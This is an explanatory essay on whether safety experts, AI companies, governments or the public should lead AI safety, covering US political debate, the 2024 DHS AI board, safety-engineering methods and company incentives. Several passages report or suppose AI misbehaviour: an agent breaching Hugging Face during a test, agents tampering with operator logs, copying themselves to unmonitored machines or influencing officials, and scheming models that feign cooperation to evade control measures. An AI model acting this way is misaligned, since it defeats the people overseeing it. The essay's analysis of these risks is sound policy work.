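# Who should lead AI safety: safety experts, AI companies, governments or the public

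## What is the dispute about, and what does it mean to lead AI safety?

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour. People disagree about how broad the term should be. Much of the work takes place inside AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Their leaders choose much of the safety research, decide when a model is ready for release and, in effect, decide how much risk everyone else faces. Critics say these leaders lack the training or incentive to manage harm to society, or the right to decide for other people. Defenders answer that only the companies have the knowledge and access that the work needs.

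### The exchange of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He also wanted government to help formalise a system of permanent evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. The next morning CNN's Jake Tapper pressed Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, on what Congress would do.

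Johnson answered that the companies should take the lead. He said Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people pushing the frontier "to know all the ins and outs of it". *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he also said the companies have a corporate responsibility to make their products safe, can halt their own work at any time, and disagree about what the guardrails should be. His other main reason was that he thought China would overtake the United States if Congress declared a moratorium, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

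Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, replied the same day. He wrote that under Johnson's reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aircraft, and that members don't need a computer science degree to see that companies should be able to turn off an AI agent that goes rogue. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, also objected. Greer thought the executives' warnings deserved attention but called the executives "self-interested billionaires", and wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities that AI affects most. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*, which carried both replies, paraphrased Johnson as saying that Congress was less qualified to write rules for AI.

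His actual words were narrower than that. Almost everyone would agree that members of Congress know less about how a model works than the engineers who train it. Johnson's position also depends on the assumption that the people who know the technology better are the right ones to lead on its safety, and Lieu's examples challenge that assumption. They show that a legislature can govern a technology its members could not build, but not that it can do so without technical help. Congress regulates aircraft through an agency that employs engineers, and it has given no agency comparable powers over AI.

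The disagreement does not follow party lines neatly. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, said that Washington should play a much bigger role and that Congress's response embarrassed him, but he also ruled out a moratorium and conceded that government often gets such things wrong (CBS News, *Transcript: Utah Gov. Spencer Cox*, 2026). Johnson told a technology forum in March that Congress must deliver "a single national framework" on AI (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). But on 29 September, hours before he and several AI executives met President Trump at the White House, he told CNBC that he hoped guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, *'I hope it's voluntary'*, 2026).

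Six chief executives signed an accord with Trump that month, but its main measures, such as internal and external auditors to assess safety, are voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has called the approach "self-policing". The usual term is self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and enforces for its own members.

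### Four jobs

Leading AI safety involves at least four jobs, though arguments about who should lead often treat it as one position that one party must hold. The first job is choosing which safety problems get researchers, money and computing time. The second is deciding whether to train a model and whether to release it; the formal power to delay or halt a training run, a test or a release is called stop authority. The third is checking whether the developer's statements about its model are true. The fourth is setting the acceptable risk, which is the level of possible harm to tolerate in return for a benefit.

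| Job | Who does it now in the United States |
|---|---|
| Choosing the safety research | Mostly the AI companies where the work needs full access to their models; universities, nonprofits and public funders choose the rest |
| Deciding whether to train or release a model | The company; no federal law gives an official a general power to refuse |
| Checking the developer's claims | The company's own staff, with outside evaluators and a federal testing centre working largely by agreement with the company |
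| Setting the acceptable risk | The company, through its own safety policy, within whatever limits general law and state AI laws impose |

An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices but is not employed by the developer. Several governments also run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without the power to regulate.

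Companies have held most of these jobs for some time. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding federal rules, complained in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) that nobody in the US government could tell a company to hold back an unsafe model. Two and a half years later, several states have passed AI laws, but the federal proposals have not become law. They include safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, compulsory incident reporting and a duty to keep a working "kill switch". These would take some of the checking, risk-setting and stop authority away from the companies, but none would change who chooses the research.

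Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is a useful test of his argument with Johnson. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make companies keep the ability to shut down their largest systems, and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It is still in committee, but House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post in November and will take control of the chamber in January.

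Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the bill counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover similar incidents. Lieu is right that people don't need technical training to want an off switch, but drafting a legal duty that covers the right incidents probably does require it. That is more a reason to give legislators expert staff than to leave the matter to the companies.

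Johnson's argument is strongest for choosing research, where a good decision depends on knowing what the models do and which experiments are feasible, and weakest for deciding how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack, but engineering can't settle whether the public should bear that risk in exchange for cheaper software or faster drug discovery.

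### Three objections

Critics of company leadership often make three complaints without separating them. Greer makes at least two, that the executives are self-interested and that they wrongly think they are best placed to make policy for all humanity. The request for independent experts suggests a third.

The objection from expertise is that the people in charge have the wrong training. Building a capable model takes different skills from safety engineering, the established discipline of finding hazards in systems such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices, and showing that those hazards are under control. Safety engineers carry out hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause a defined loss, before that loss happens. They also write safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many take a sociotechnical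 view, treating the system as the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. When Johnson credited the companies with superior qualifications, he meant knowledge of the models, which may not include knowledge of how to prevent harm.

The objection from incentive is that executives may not act on what they know, even if they know as much as they claim. A company that releases a model early collects the revenue, but if a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision an externality. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a version of this objection in December 2026, saying that the conduct of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed why Congress could not trust technology executives to police themselves. Her example is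 weak evidence on AI safety, though the general point about who bears the harm does not depend on it. The hearing concerned Huang's personal conduct and the security of chip exports, and Nvidia's business is selling the processors on which other firms train their models.

The dispute is also about legitimacy, meaning who has the right to decide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies themselves see a good chance that human life will end if they succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. He compared the undertaking to Russian roulette. The objection is stronger than the comparison suggests, because the companies would be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to play. In a September poll that the Associated Press ran with the research centre NORC,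 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", which is evidence of discontent with the pace but not of whom they would put in charge.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another:

- **Knowledge without a trusted incentive.** Amodei runs a company that trains some of the most capable models, so he has the knowledge Johnson had in mind. Doubt attaches to his incentive, because Anthropic earns its money from the models he proposes to slow. His essay counts for something against the crudest form of that doubt. Still, he called on the whole industry to slow down, which would cost Anthropic less than slowing down alone.
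- **Knowledge without a mandate.** Russell has long technical experience and does not run an AI company. No electorate has chosen him to set the level of risk for anyone.
- **A mandate without the capacity.** Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, has a mandate from voters. At a House roundtable in April 2026 he said he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). He was doubting the institution's ability to act; Johnson's remark supplies the matching doubt about what its members know.

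Distinguishing the objections matters in practice because they call for different remedies. A company could hire a hundred safety engineers and meet the complaint about expertise while leaving its commercial incentives unchanged. Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, has called for civil and criminal liability, which would give decision-makers a stronger incentive to avoid harm but would not make them more expert. Handing a decision to an elected government answers the complaint about legitimacy but may worsen the one about expertise. It also risks regulatory capture, in which a public regulator shifts towards the interests of the industry it oversees. A regulator that lacks knowledge is especially vulnerable because the industry holds most of the information it needs.

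### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The United States has already tried putting AI executives on a government AI safety body. On 26 April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which President Biden had ordered the year before. The board was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, which spans 16 sectors, from power grids to health care. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board* that Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, would chair the board and that it would meet in May and then quarterly.

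Federal News Network published the full list of 22 members. Sorted by the posts they held at the time, they divide as follows.

| Background | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of technology companies | 10 | Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Huang (Nvidia), Krishna (IBM), Nadella (Microsoft), Narayen (Adobe), Pichai (Alphabet), Robbins (Cisco), Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Su (AMD) |
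| Chief executives of other large companies | 3 | Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Public officials | 3 | Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Moore (governor of Maryland), Prabhakar (White House science office) |
| Civil rights and digital rights groups | 3 | Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
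| University and think tank | 2 | Li (Stanford), Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |
| AI testing organisation | 1 | Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) |

Chief executives of large companies thus held 13 of the 22 seats. The Center for AI Policy objected that a board on essential infrastructure had "10 AI companies and 0 utility companies". The count of ten is right only if "AI company" includes makers of chips, network equipment and design software; Federal News Network put the number of major AI developers at four. The objection about utilities is stronger, because an airline and an oil producer had seats but no electricity or water utility did, though protecting the power grid was among the board's tasks. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* also reported criticism that nobody represented developers who publish their models openly.

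The department justified its choice by the members' expertise. Its website described them as "AI experts from the private sector and government", and Mayorkas thanked them for giving the country their "time and expertise". There is a fair case for this, since a body that advises grid operators on how AI systems fail needs information from the people who build those systems, and in 2024 much of it was available nowhere else. But the description uses "expert" to cover several kinds of knowledge. None of the 22 listed posts was in safety engineering, and running Adobe or Occidental Petroleum does not obviously prepare someone to analyse hazards in a power network.

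Many of the board's members sold the products that its advice would cover, which left it open to an objection about incentives. For legitimacy, it had two elected members, a governor and a mayor, and three from rights organisations. It held none of the four jobs. It could recommend practices to infrastructure operators, but it could not stop a release, compel a test or set a level of risk. The complaint about its make-up therefore overstated its power, and the Center for AI Policy itself regarded the board's lack of authority as the bigger problem.

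The board lasted less than nine months. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025). Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* reports that the journalist Eric Geller named the AI board among those affected. A letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that every president may choose new advisers but called it shortsighted to dismiss the old ones before replacements were ready. The administration has since relied on other bodies, including the testing centre and a new Super Intelligence Force.

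Huffman's memo removed both executives and civil rights leaders from the board. Altman and Amodei still decided what their companies trained and when to release it, but the rights advocates, the mayor and the governor lost the one formal route the board had given them to advise the department on AI safety.

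## What expertise does AI safety work need?

None of the 22 people on the Homeland Security board held a post in safety engineering. Whether that was a serious gap depends on what safety engineers know that AI researchers do not, and on how much of that knowledge applies to AI. At least five kinds of background are relevant to AI safety work, and each has blind spots.

| Background | What it contributes | What it tends to miss |
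|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research | How models learn, what they can do and which experiments are feasible | Harm from a model that works as intended, and the organisation around it |
| Safety engineering | Methods for finding hazards before an accident and showing that they are under control | Behaviour that comes out of training and that nobody specified |
| Computer security | The assumption that an opponent is looking for the weakest point | Harm that needs no attacker |
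| Social science | How organisations come to ignore warnings, and which groups bear the harm | A test that settles whether a given model is ready for release |
| Knowledge of the field of use | What goes wrong in a real clinic, bank or power station | How the model works, and errors that the field has learned to live with |

The widest disagreement is between machine learning researchers, who build and study models that learn from data, and safety engineers. Both call their work safety but often mean different things by it.

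### The safety engineers' complaint

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in critical systems such as nuclear plants and power grids, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies keep the vocabulary of an established discipline but drop its methods. They wrote mainly about military systems, but the companies use the same vocabulary for civilian products.

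In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not expose people, the environment or critical assets to more risk than society has agreed to tolerate. Khlaaf and West find that AI companies instead use the word for alignment, which is the effort to make a model pursue the goals people intend, and for the evaluation of capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A system can do well on both and still cause harm while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. For example, a delivery planner could follow its instructions and send lorries past a school when children are arriving.

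Khlaaf and West also object to how AI companies use "safety case". Engineers write a safety case for one application in one operating environment, to show that the system meets a threshold set beforehand. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described a robustness target based on a safety case, so the safety case would help set the threshold that the system should be tested against. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security it means a staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder. At AI companies it usually means prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output. Khlaaf and West fear that an official who sees these terms in a supplier's documents will assume that the supplier did the traditional work, and will approve the system.

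Two sources support their description of company practice. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from a campaign group, found that companies still lacked independent oversight, transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds. Companies may do more internally than they publish, but outsiders can't rely on analysis they haven't seen.

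The complaint applies less well to AI safety research as a whole. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. Very few dealt with human extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk, often an engineering or security problem. But the reviewers included safety engineering journals in their search, and academic papers are poor evidence of what a company does before a release.

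Khlaaf and West also treat the idea that a model might cause harm on its own initiative as speculation. That view was arguable in early 2025, but it is much harder to defend after the Hugging Face breach. Their case for assessing the whole system still holds up fairly well, because the breach began inside a test and the arrangements for containing the model mattered as much as the model did.

### Accidents as failures of control

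Much of the safety engineers' case rests on the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers break a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine these estimates. They treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened wall bursts under pressure. Engineers try to break the chain with a coating, a thicker wall or a relief valve.

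Leveson thinks this works for simple electrical and mechanical equipment but poorly for systems that depend on software. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate the difference in the *STPA Handbook* with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to cut the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, since the sensors behaved normally for their type and the software worked as specified.

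Leveson therefore describes accidents as failures of control. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it and keeps a process model, which is its record of the process's state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains that in the lander, false feedback produced a false process model (the craft is on the ground), which led to the wrong command. People and institutions are controllers too. A pilot controls an aircraft, an airline's managers control what pilots may do, and a regulator controls the airline, and the feedback each receives can arrive late or not at all. Safety means enforcing limits on what the whole system does, so making each part more reliable may not help.

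The method based on this theory is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older techniques found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, which is a reason to treat their summary with some caution. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though no lives depended on the service.

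### An agent that is right 99% of the time

A common way to judge an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, is to measure how often it gets a step right. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

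If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about 63% of its 100-step runs will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At 99.99% per step, only about 1% will (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). A small improvement in per-step accuracy therefore determines whether the agent is usable for long tasks.

A safety engineer would accept the arithmetic but question the assumption that steps are independent, meaning that an error at one tells you nothing about the others. This is rarely true of agents. One that misreads a patient's date of birth at step 3 will probably carry the mistake into steps 4 to 100. You also can't tell from the per-step figure how errors are spread across runs. With 99% accuracy at every step, the share of error-free runs could be anything from zero, if every run contains exactly one mistake, to 99%, if one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest are perfect.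 But in the second case a failed run is wrong at every step, and staff who have watched dozens of perfect runs may have stopped checking.

Assuming that errors are independent is more dangerous when engineers rely on backups. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, and a second model checks its work and misses 1% of those errors. If the misses were independent of the errors, about one step in 10,000 would contain an undetected error. But if the checker is a copy of the same model, it may misread an ambiguous referral letter the same way the agent did, and the true figure could be close to one in 100.

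Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which a fault disabled the safeguard against it. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves could not move.

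Safety engineers use numerical targets. The strictest level on the scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce allows a protective function to fail between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the times it is needed. That target applies to a single function with a defined job, such as shutting off a pump, so it isn't comparable with an AI agent's accuracy per step. Accuracy per step also doesn't measure how serious an error is, so a misspelt greeting counts the same as a cancelled cancer scan.

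### A hazard analysis for a hospital booking agent

A hypothetical AI agent reads doctors' referrals, texts patients, and books, moves and cancels hospital appointments. An analyst using Leveson's method would not start by examining the model.

The work begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the hospital these might be the death or injury of a patient, the exposure of private medical information, and wasted clinic time. The analyst then looks for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here are three:

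- A patient waits longer than the condition allows.
- A patient arrives without the preparation that the procedure requires.
- Someone outside the care team can see a patient's details.

Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because the description should define what "unsafe" means. They also advise against naming a component. "The language model makes an error" would be a poor description because it would lead analysts to examine only the model.

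Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out. The first hazard becomes the constraint that every patient must be seen within the time limit set by a doctor. If a patient is not seen in time, a further constraint is that the hospital must find out and offer another appointment.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure. The agent controls the calendar, booking clerks supervise the agent, doctors set the priorities, and managers decide how many clerks there are. For each action a controller can take, the analyst considers four ways it could create a hazard.

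| How control goes wrong | Example | Constraint on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It takes no action | A doctor marks a referral urgent and the agent leaves the patient in the routine queue | Offer every urgent patient a slot within the doctor's limit |
| It acts when it should not | The agent cancels an urgent scan because the patient has not confirmed by text | Never cancel an urgent appointment without a clerk's approval |
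| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent gives up the old slot before it has secured a new one | Keep the old slot until the new booking is complete |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops trying to reach a patient after one day | Keep trying, or pass the case to a clerk, until the patient answers |

The last stage is to explain how each failure could happen. In the example of the cancelled scan, the patient has changed her phone number, but the hospital's records still hold the old one. The messaging service reports that the agent's message was delivered. The agent waits 48 hours, as its rules require, then records that the patient does not want the scan and gives the slot to someone else. Every step was correct, and a test of the agent's accuracy would score this run at 100%. As with the lander, the cause is a false process model, because the agent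 treats silence as refusal.

Better feedback, unlike a better language model, might remove this hazard. For example, a clerk could telephone patients from a daily list of urgent cases with no future appointment. Thinking of this requires knowing that patients change their numbers and that the sickest are often the hardest to reach, which a booking clerk is more likely to know than a machine learning researcher or a safety engineer.

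### The organisation around the model

Requiring a clerk to approve cancellations is a sensible constraint only if the clerk has time to check each one. If managers expect one person to approve 300 before lunch, the approvals will provide little protection, and the clerk will take the blame when a patient dies.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes relying on a human backup as kicking the can. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works lose track of what it is doing, so a human backup protects less than it appears to. In 2018 an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver.

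The paper draws six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Organisations push responsibility down to operators, misjudge risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news and assume that safe components make a safe system. Kroll and colleagues think that most technical AI safety work repeats the last of these mistakes. Alignment training, benchmarks, red-teaming and output filters all test or improve the model. They think such work is necessary but cannot establish safety on its own. They follow Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who hold that AI safety is as much social and organisational as technical. One of the four authors works at Google Research, so the critique comes partly from inside the industry.

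*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applied Leveson's ideas to the governance of AI. Dobbe made the argument more harshly in AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion article on the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that software becomes unsafe once it is too complex for anyone to say what it should and should not do, and that the largest models passed that point by design. He called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and concluded that certifying such models would achieve nothing.

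Calling a model "unsafe by design" goes too far. If harm depends on how people use a model, as Dobbe also says, then that label judges the model apart from its use just as much as "safe" does. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a more workable aim, "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

Kroll and colleagues also overreach when they reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from systems already in use. Their six lessons don't require this. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that borrows the title of Leveson's main book, uses her framework to analyse the danger they set aside, that people might lose control of advanced AI. The essay, by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI safety institute, notes that, unlike a brake or a reactor, a capable AI agent can act on its own controllers. It might tamper with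 the logs that its operators read, copy itself to a machine that nobody monitors or influence the officials who write the rules.

Computer security is essential here because its specialists routinely ask how something might try to get past a check, which a safety engineer doesn't need to ask about a valve. They also deal with theft. Every developer's policy covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) included a commitment to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But security would not have helped the hospital patient who lost her scan, since no attacker was involved and even a perfectly secure booking agent would have cancelled it.

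Social scientists can explain why organisations fail to act on hazards they know about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, showed how NASA came to treat a known defect as normal because earlier flights had survived it. Kroll and colleagues mention a single study in which a sociologist was especially valuable as a critic of a safety argument. They add that critics appointed to play devil's advocate have little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality, and they warn managers against treating culture as something to install. Social science therefore offers good questions and a record of past failures, but much less help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

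Knowledge of the field where an AI system is used can reveal a hazard that everyone else has missed. Kroll and colleagues discuss an American health care model that chose patients for extra care according to how much their treatment had cost. Less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure was biased. Someone who knew how American patients get care, and who pays for it, might have noticed the problem.

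However, insiders miss some problems too. Most pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood, are far less accurate on darker skin. Researchers in earlier studies judged the error acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert only in 2021.

### The machine learning researchers' reply

The booking agent was an easy case because it had one employer, a short list of actions and a job that the hospital could describe. Machine learning researchers reply that the models causing most concern have none of these. Dietterich (2025), a machine learning researcher sympathetic to safety engineering, lists its traditional steps. Engineers define the conditions in which a system will operate, divide them into scenarios, analyse the hazards in each, decide how much risk is acceptable, design the system to stay within that limit and then check that it does. A company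 that trains a general-purpose model can't complete the first step because it doesn't know whether customers will use the model to write poems, manage a warehouse or give medical advice.

Nobody can write a full specification for "answer any question helpfully", so engineers can't check a model against one. Engineers can calculate a bridge's load from its plans, but a model's code reveals very little about how it will respond to a new request, because its behaviour comes from training, which sets billions of numbers that no one chose individually. Inherited safety methods assume that engineers understand the system almost fully, so on this view researchers need new science before they can offer anything comparable for AI. Established engineering bodies partly agree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out a research agenda, which implies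 that existing methods are not enough.

The reply is a strong objection to methods that multiply the failure rates of components, since a model's errors do not behave like mechanical wear. It is a weaker objection to Leveson's method, which starts from losses and does not require anyone to know why a controller makes a mistake. Airlines cannot see inside a pilot's mind either, and they manage the risk of error with procedures, instruments and a second pilot. Khlaaf and West answer the point about general use by refusing to assess general safety. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and they have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West concede that training models for general tasks increases the number of ways they can fail.

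Kroll and colleagues add that the software industry has managed unpredictable systems before. Large online platforms change constantly and fail in unforeseen ways, yet they stay available because their operators rehearse failures, review each one and agree in advance when to delay a launch. This precedent is limited because those operators accept a planned amount of failure and a website can recover from a ten-minute outage, whereas some AI failures may be irreversible.

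A similar limit applies to safety engineering in general, where much of the knowledge comes from accidents. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that present-day fixes won't scale to a superintelligent system, and answers that aircraft inspection also developed step by step from decades of failures. That is reassuring only if the early failures are small enough to survive, so it won't reassure anyone who believes that the first serious loss of control could be irreversible. Neither discipline has evidence that settles whether it could be.

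### Safety cases for AI

Safety cases offer a practical test of whether safety methods inherited from other fields work for AI. If AI were too unusual for those methods, nobody should be able to write a safety case for it, whereas companies should already be able to produce convincing ones if the methods carried over intact.

Mylius lists several proposals from 2024 for how AI developers could use safety cases, along with a worked sketch that Korbak and colleagues published in 2025. The sketch is about an agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to send secret code to outsiders. Its argument is that the safeguards around the agent would stop it even if it were trying to cause harm.

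The paper had to specify a setting, a user, a set of permissions and a loss, as the safety engineers said it would. A general-purpose model can therefore have a fixed use once someone decides where to deploy it. But the evidence that it is safe has to come from machine learning and security. One team designs attacks and trains models to carry them out, and another team tries to detect them. Older industries never had to show that a component would fail if it tried to deceive its inspectors, and it is still unclear how well such a test predicts the behaviour of a more capable model.

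Mylius also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because it is hard to secure models well enough and to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing another aim. A safety case that lacks this evidence is still useful because it shows decision-makers what the company does not know, and neither difficulty is a fault in the safety case format.

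Mylius also points out that a case can only cover the hazards its writers thought of, and without a systematic search they can't be confident that they have found the important ones. STPA makes the search more thorough but can't guarantee a complete list, since people still choose which losses to consider. Developers may also argue towards the conclusion they want. Khlaaf and West describe an established engineering remedy, in which the writers include "defeaters", statements of how the argument could be wrong, and have to answer each one.

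Khlaaf and West would still object that the recent proposals lack a numerical threshold that anyone outside the industry has agreed to. They are right that without one, a safety case can show only that a system meets its developer's own standard. Governments are as responsible as engineers for the missing threshold.

### Doing the work and judging it

No single person has all five kinds of knowledge, so a leader will always depend on other people's. A distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans helps in judging how much a leader needs to know. They separate contributory expertise, which lets a person do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which lets a person discuss that work competently with practitioners without being able to do it. People acquire interactional expertise through long contact with practitioners, so reading a briefing paper is not enough.

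How much expertise a leader needs depends on the job. Choosing safety research calls for something close to contributory expertise in machine learning, because a person who has never run such experiments will struggle to tell which ones are promising. Checking a developer's claims also takes contributory expertise, in security, safety engineering and machine learning, though it can be spread across a team. The person who decides whether to release a model needs interactional expertise in several fields. That person does not have to carry out a hazard analysis, but should be able to ask who chose the losses it covers, whether a backup shares a weakness with the system it backs up, and what a booking clerk thought of the plan.

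Executives who trained as machine learning researchers have the first kind of expertise in one field, but this does not give them the second kind in the others. People who spend their careers improving models rarely have reason to ask whether two safeguards draw on the same power supply. Safety engineers who have never worked with a large model have the opposite weakness, and may overestimate how much its developers can specify.

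In his remark about Congress, Mike Johnson held legislators to the standard of contributory expertise, which writing a law does not require. But legislators or their staff do need interactional expertise to write it well.

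## Do AI companies have enough incentive to prevent harm to others?

A company might not pay to fix its hospital booking agent even if it knew the agent was cancelling urgent scans, because patients would bear most of the harm. A simple model shows how much this externality reduces spending on safety and what could increase that spending.

### What the company pays and what everyone pays

Let x be what a company spends on safety, p(x) the chance of a particular harm once it has spent that amount, H the size of the harm in dollars, and s the share of the harm that would fall on the company itself. A company that considers only its own costs chooses x to minimise:

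x + s·p(x)·H

For society as a whole, s is 1, because somebody bears every dollar of the harm.

Suppose a $50 million measure would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It would save society an expected $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion), twice its cost. A company that bears 20% of the harm would save only $20 million, so it would not buy the measure. The purchase would pay off for the company only if it bore more than 50% of the harm.

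More generally, a company keeps spending on safety until the next dollar saves it less than a dollar. If p(x) is the probability of harm after spending x, H is the total harm to everyone, and s is the share the company bears, it stops where −p′(x)·H = 1/s. With a share of 20%, it stops when one more dollar would still prevent $5 of expected harm to everyone.

These figures are invented. The real value of s is hard to estimate because it depends on lawsuits that nobody has brought yet and on how customers would react to a disaster that has not happened.

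In the model, some harms are not worth preventing, because society also stops spending when another dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. Sam Altman made a similar point to Politico in 2026, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, according to the L.A. Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*. A company also captures only part of the good its products do, so it may release useful ones too slowly. Still, a company with a low s will tolerate more harm than the people harmed would.

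### Reputation, customers and recruitment

Defenders of the companies reply that a disaster would cost a developer much more than the damages a court awards. In the example, the company expects to pay $2 billion of a $10 billion harm. If losing customers' trust also cost it $3 billion in future profit, its total loss would be $5 billion and s would reach the 50% threshold. A damaged reputation therefore raises s if people can tell whose model was responsible. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that blame is hard to assign when several companies' systems interact to cause harm.

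AI companies have a good incentive to prevent harm to their customers, because customers will pay for protection from it, but less incentive to prevent harm to others. A bank will pay more for a model that calculates correctly, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a criminal from using the same model against a hospital.

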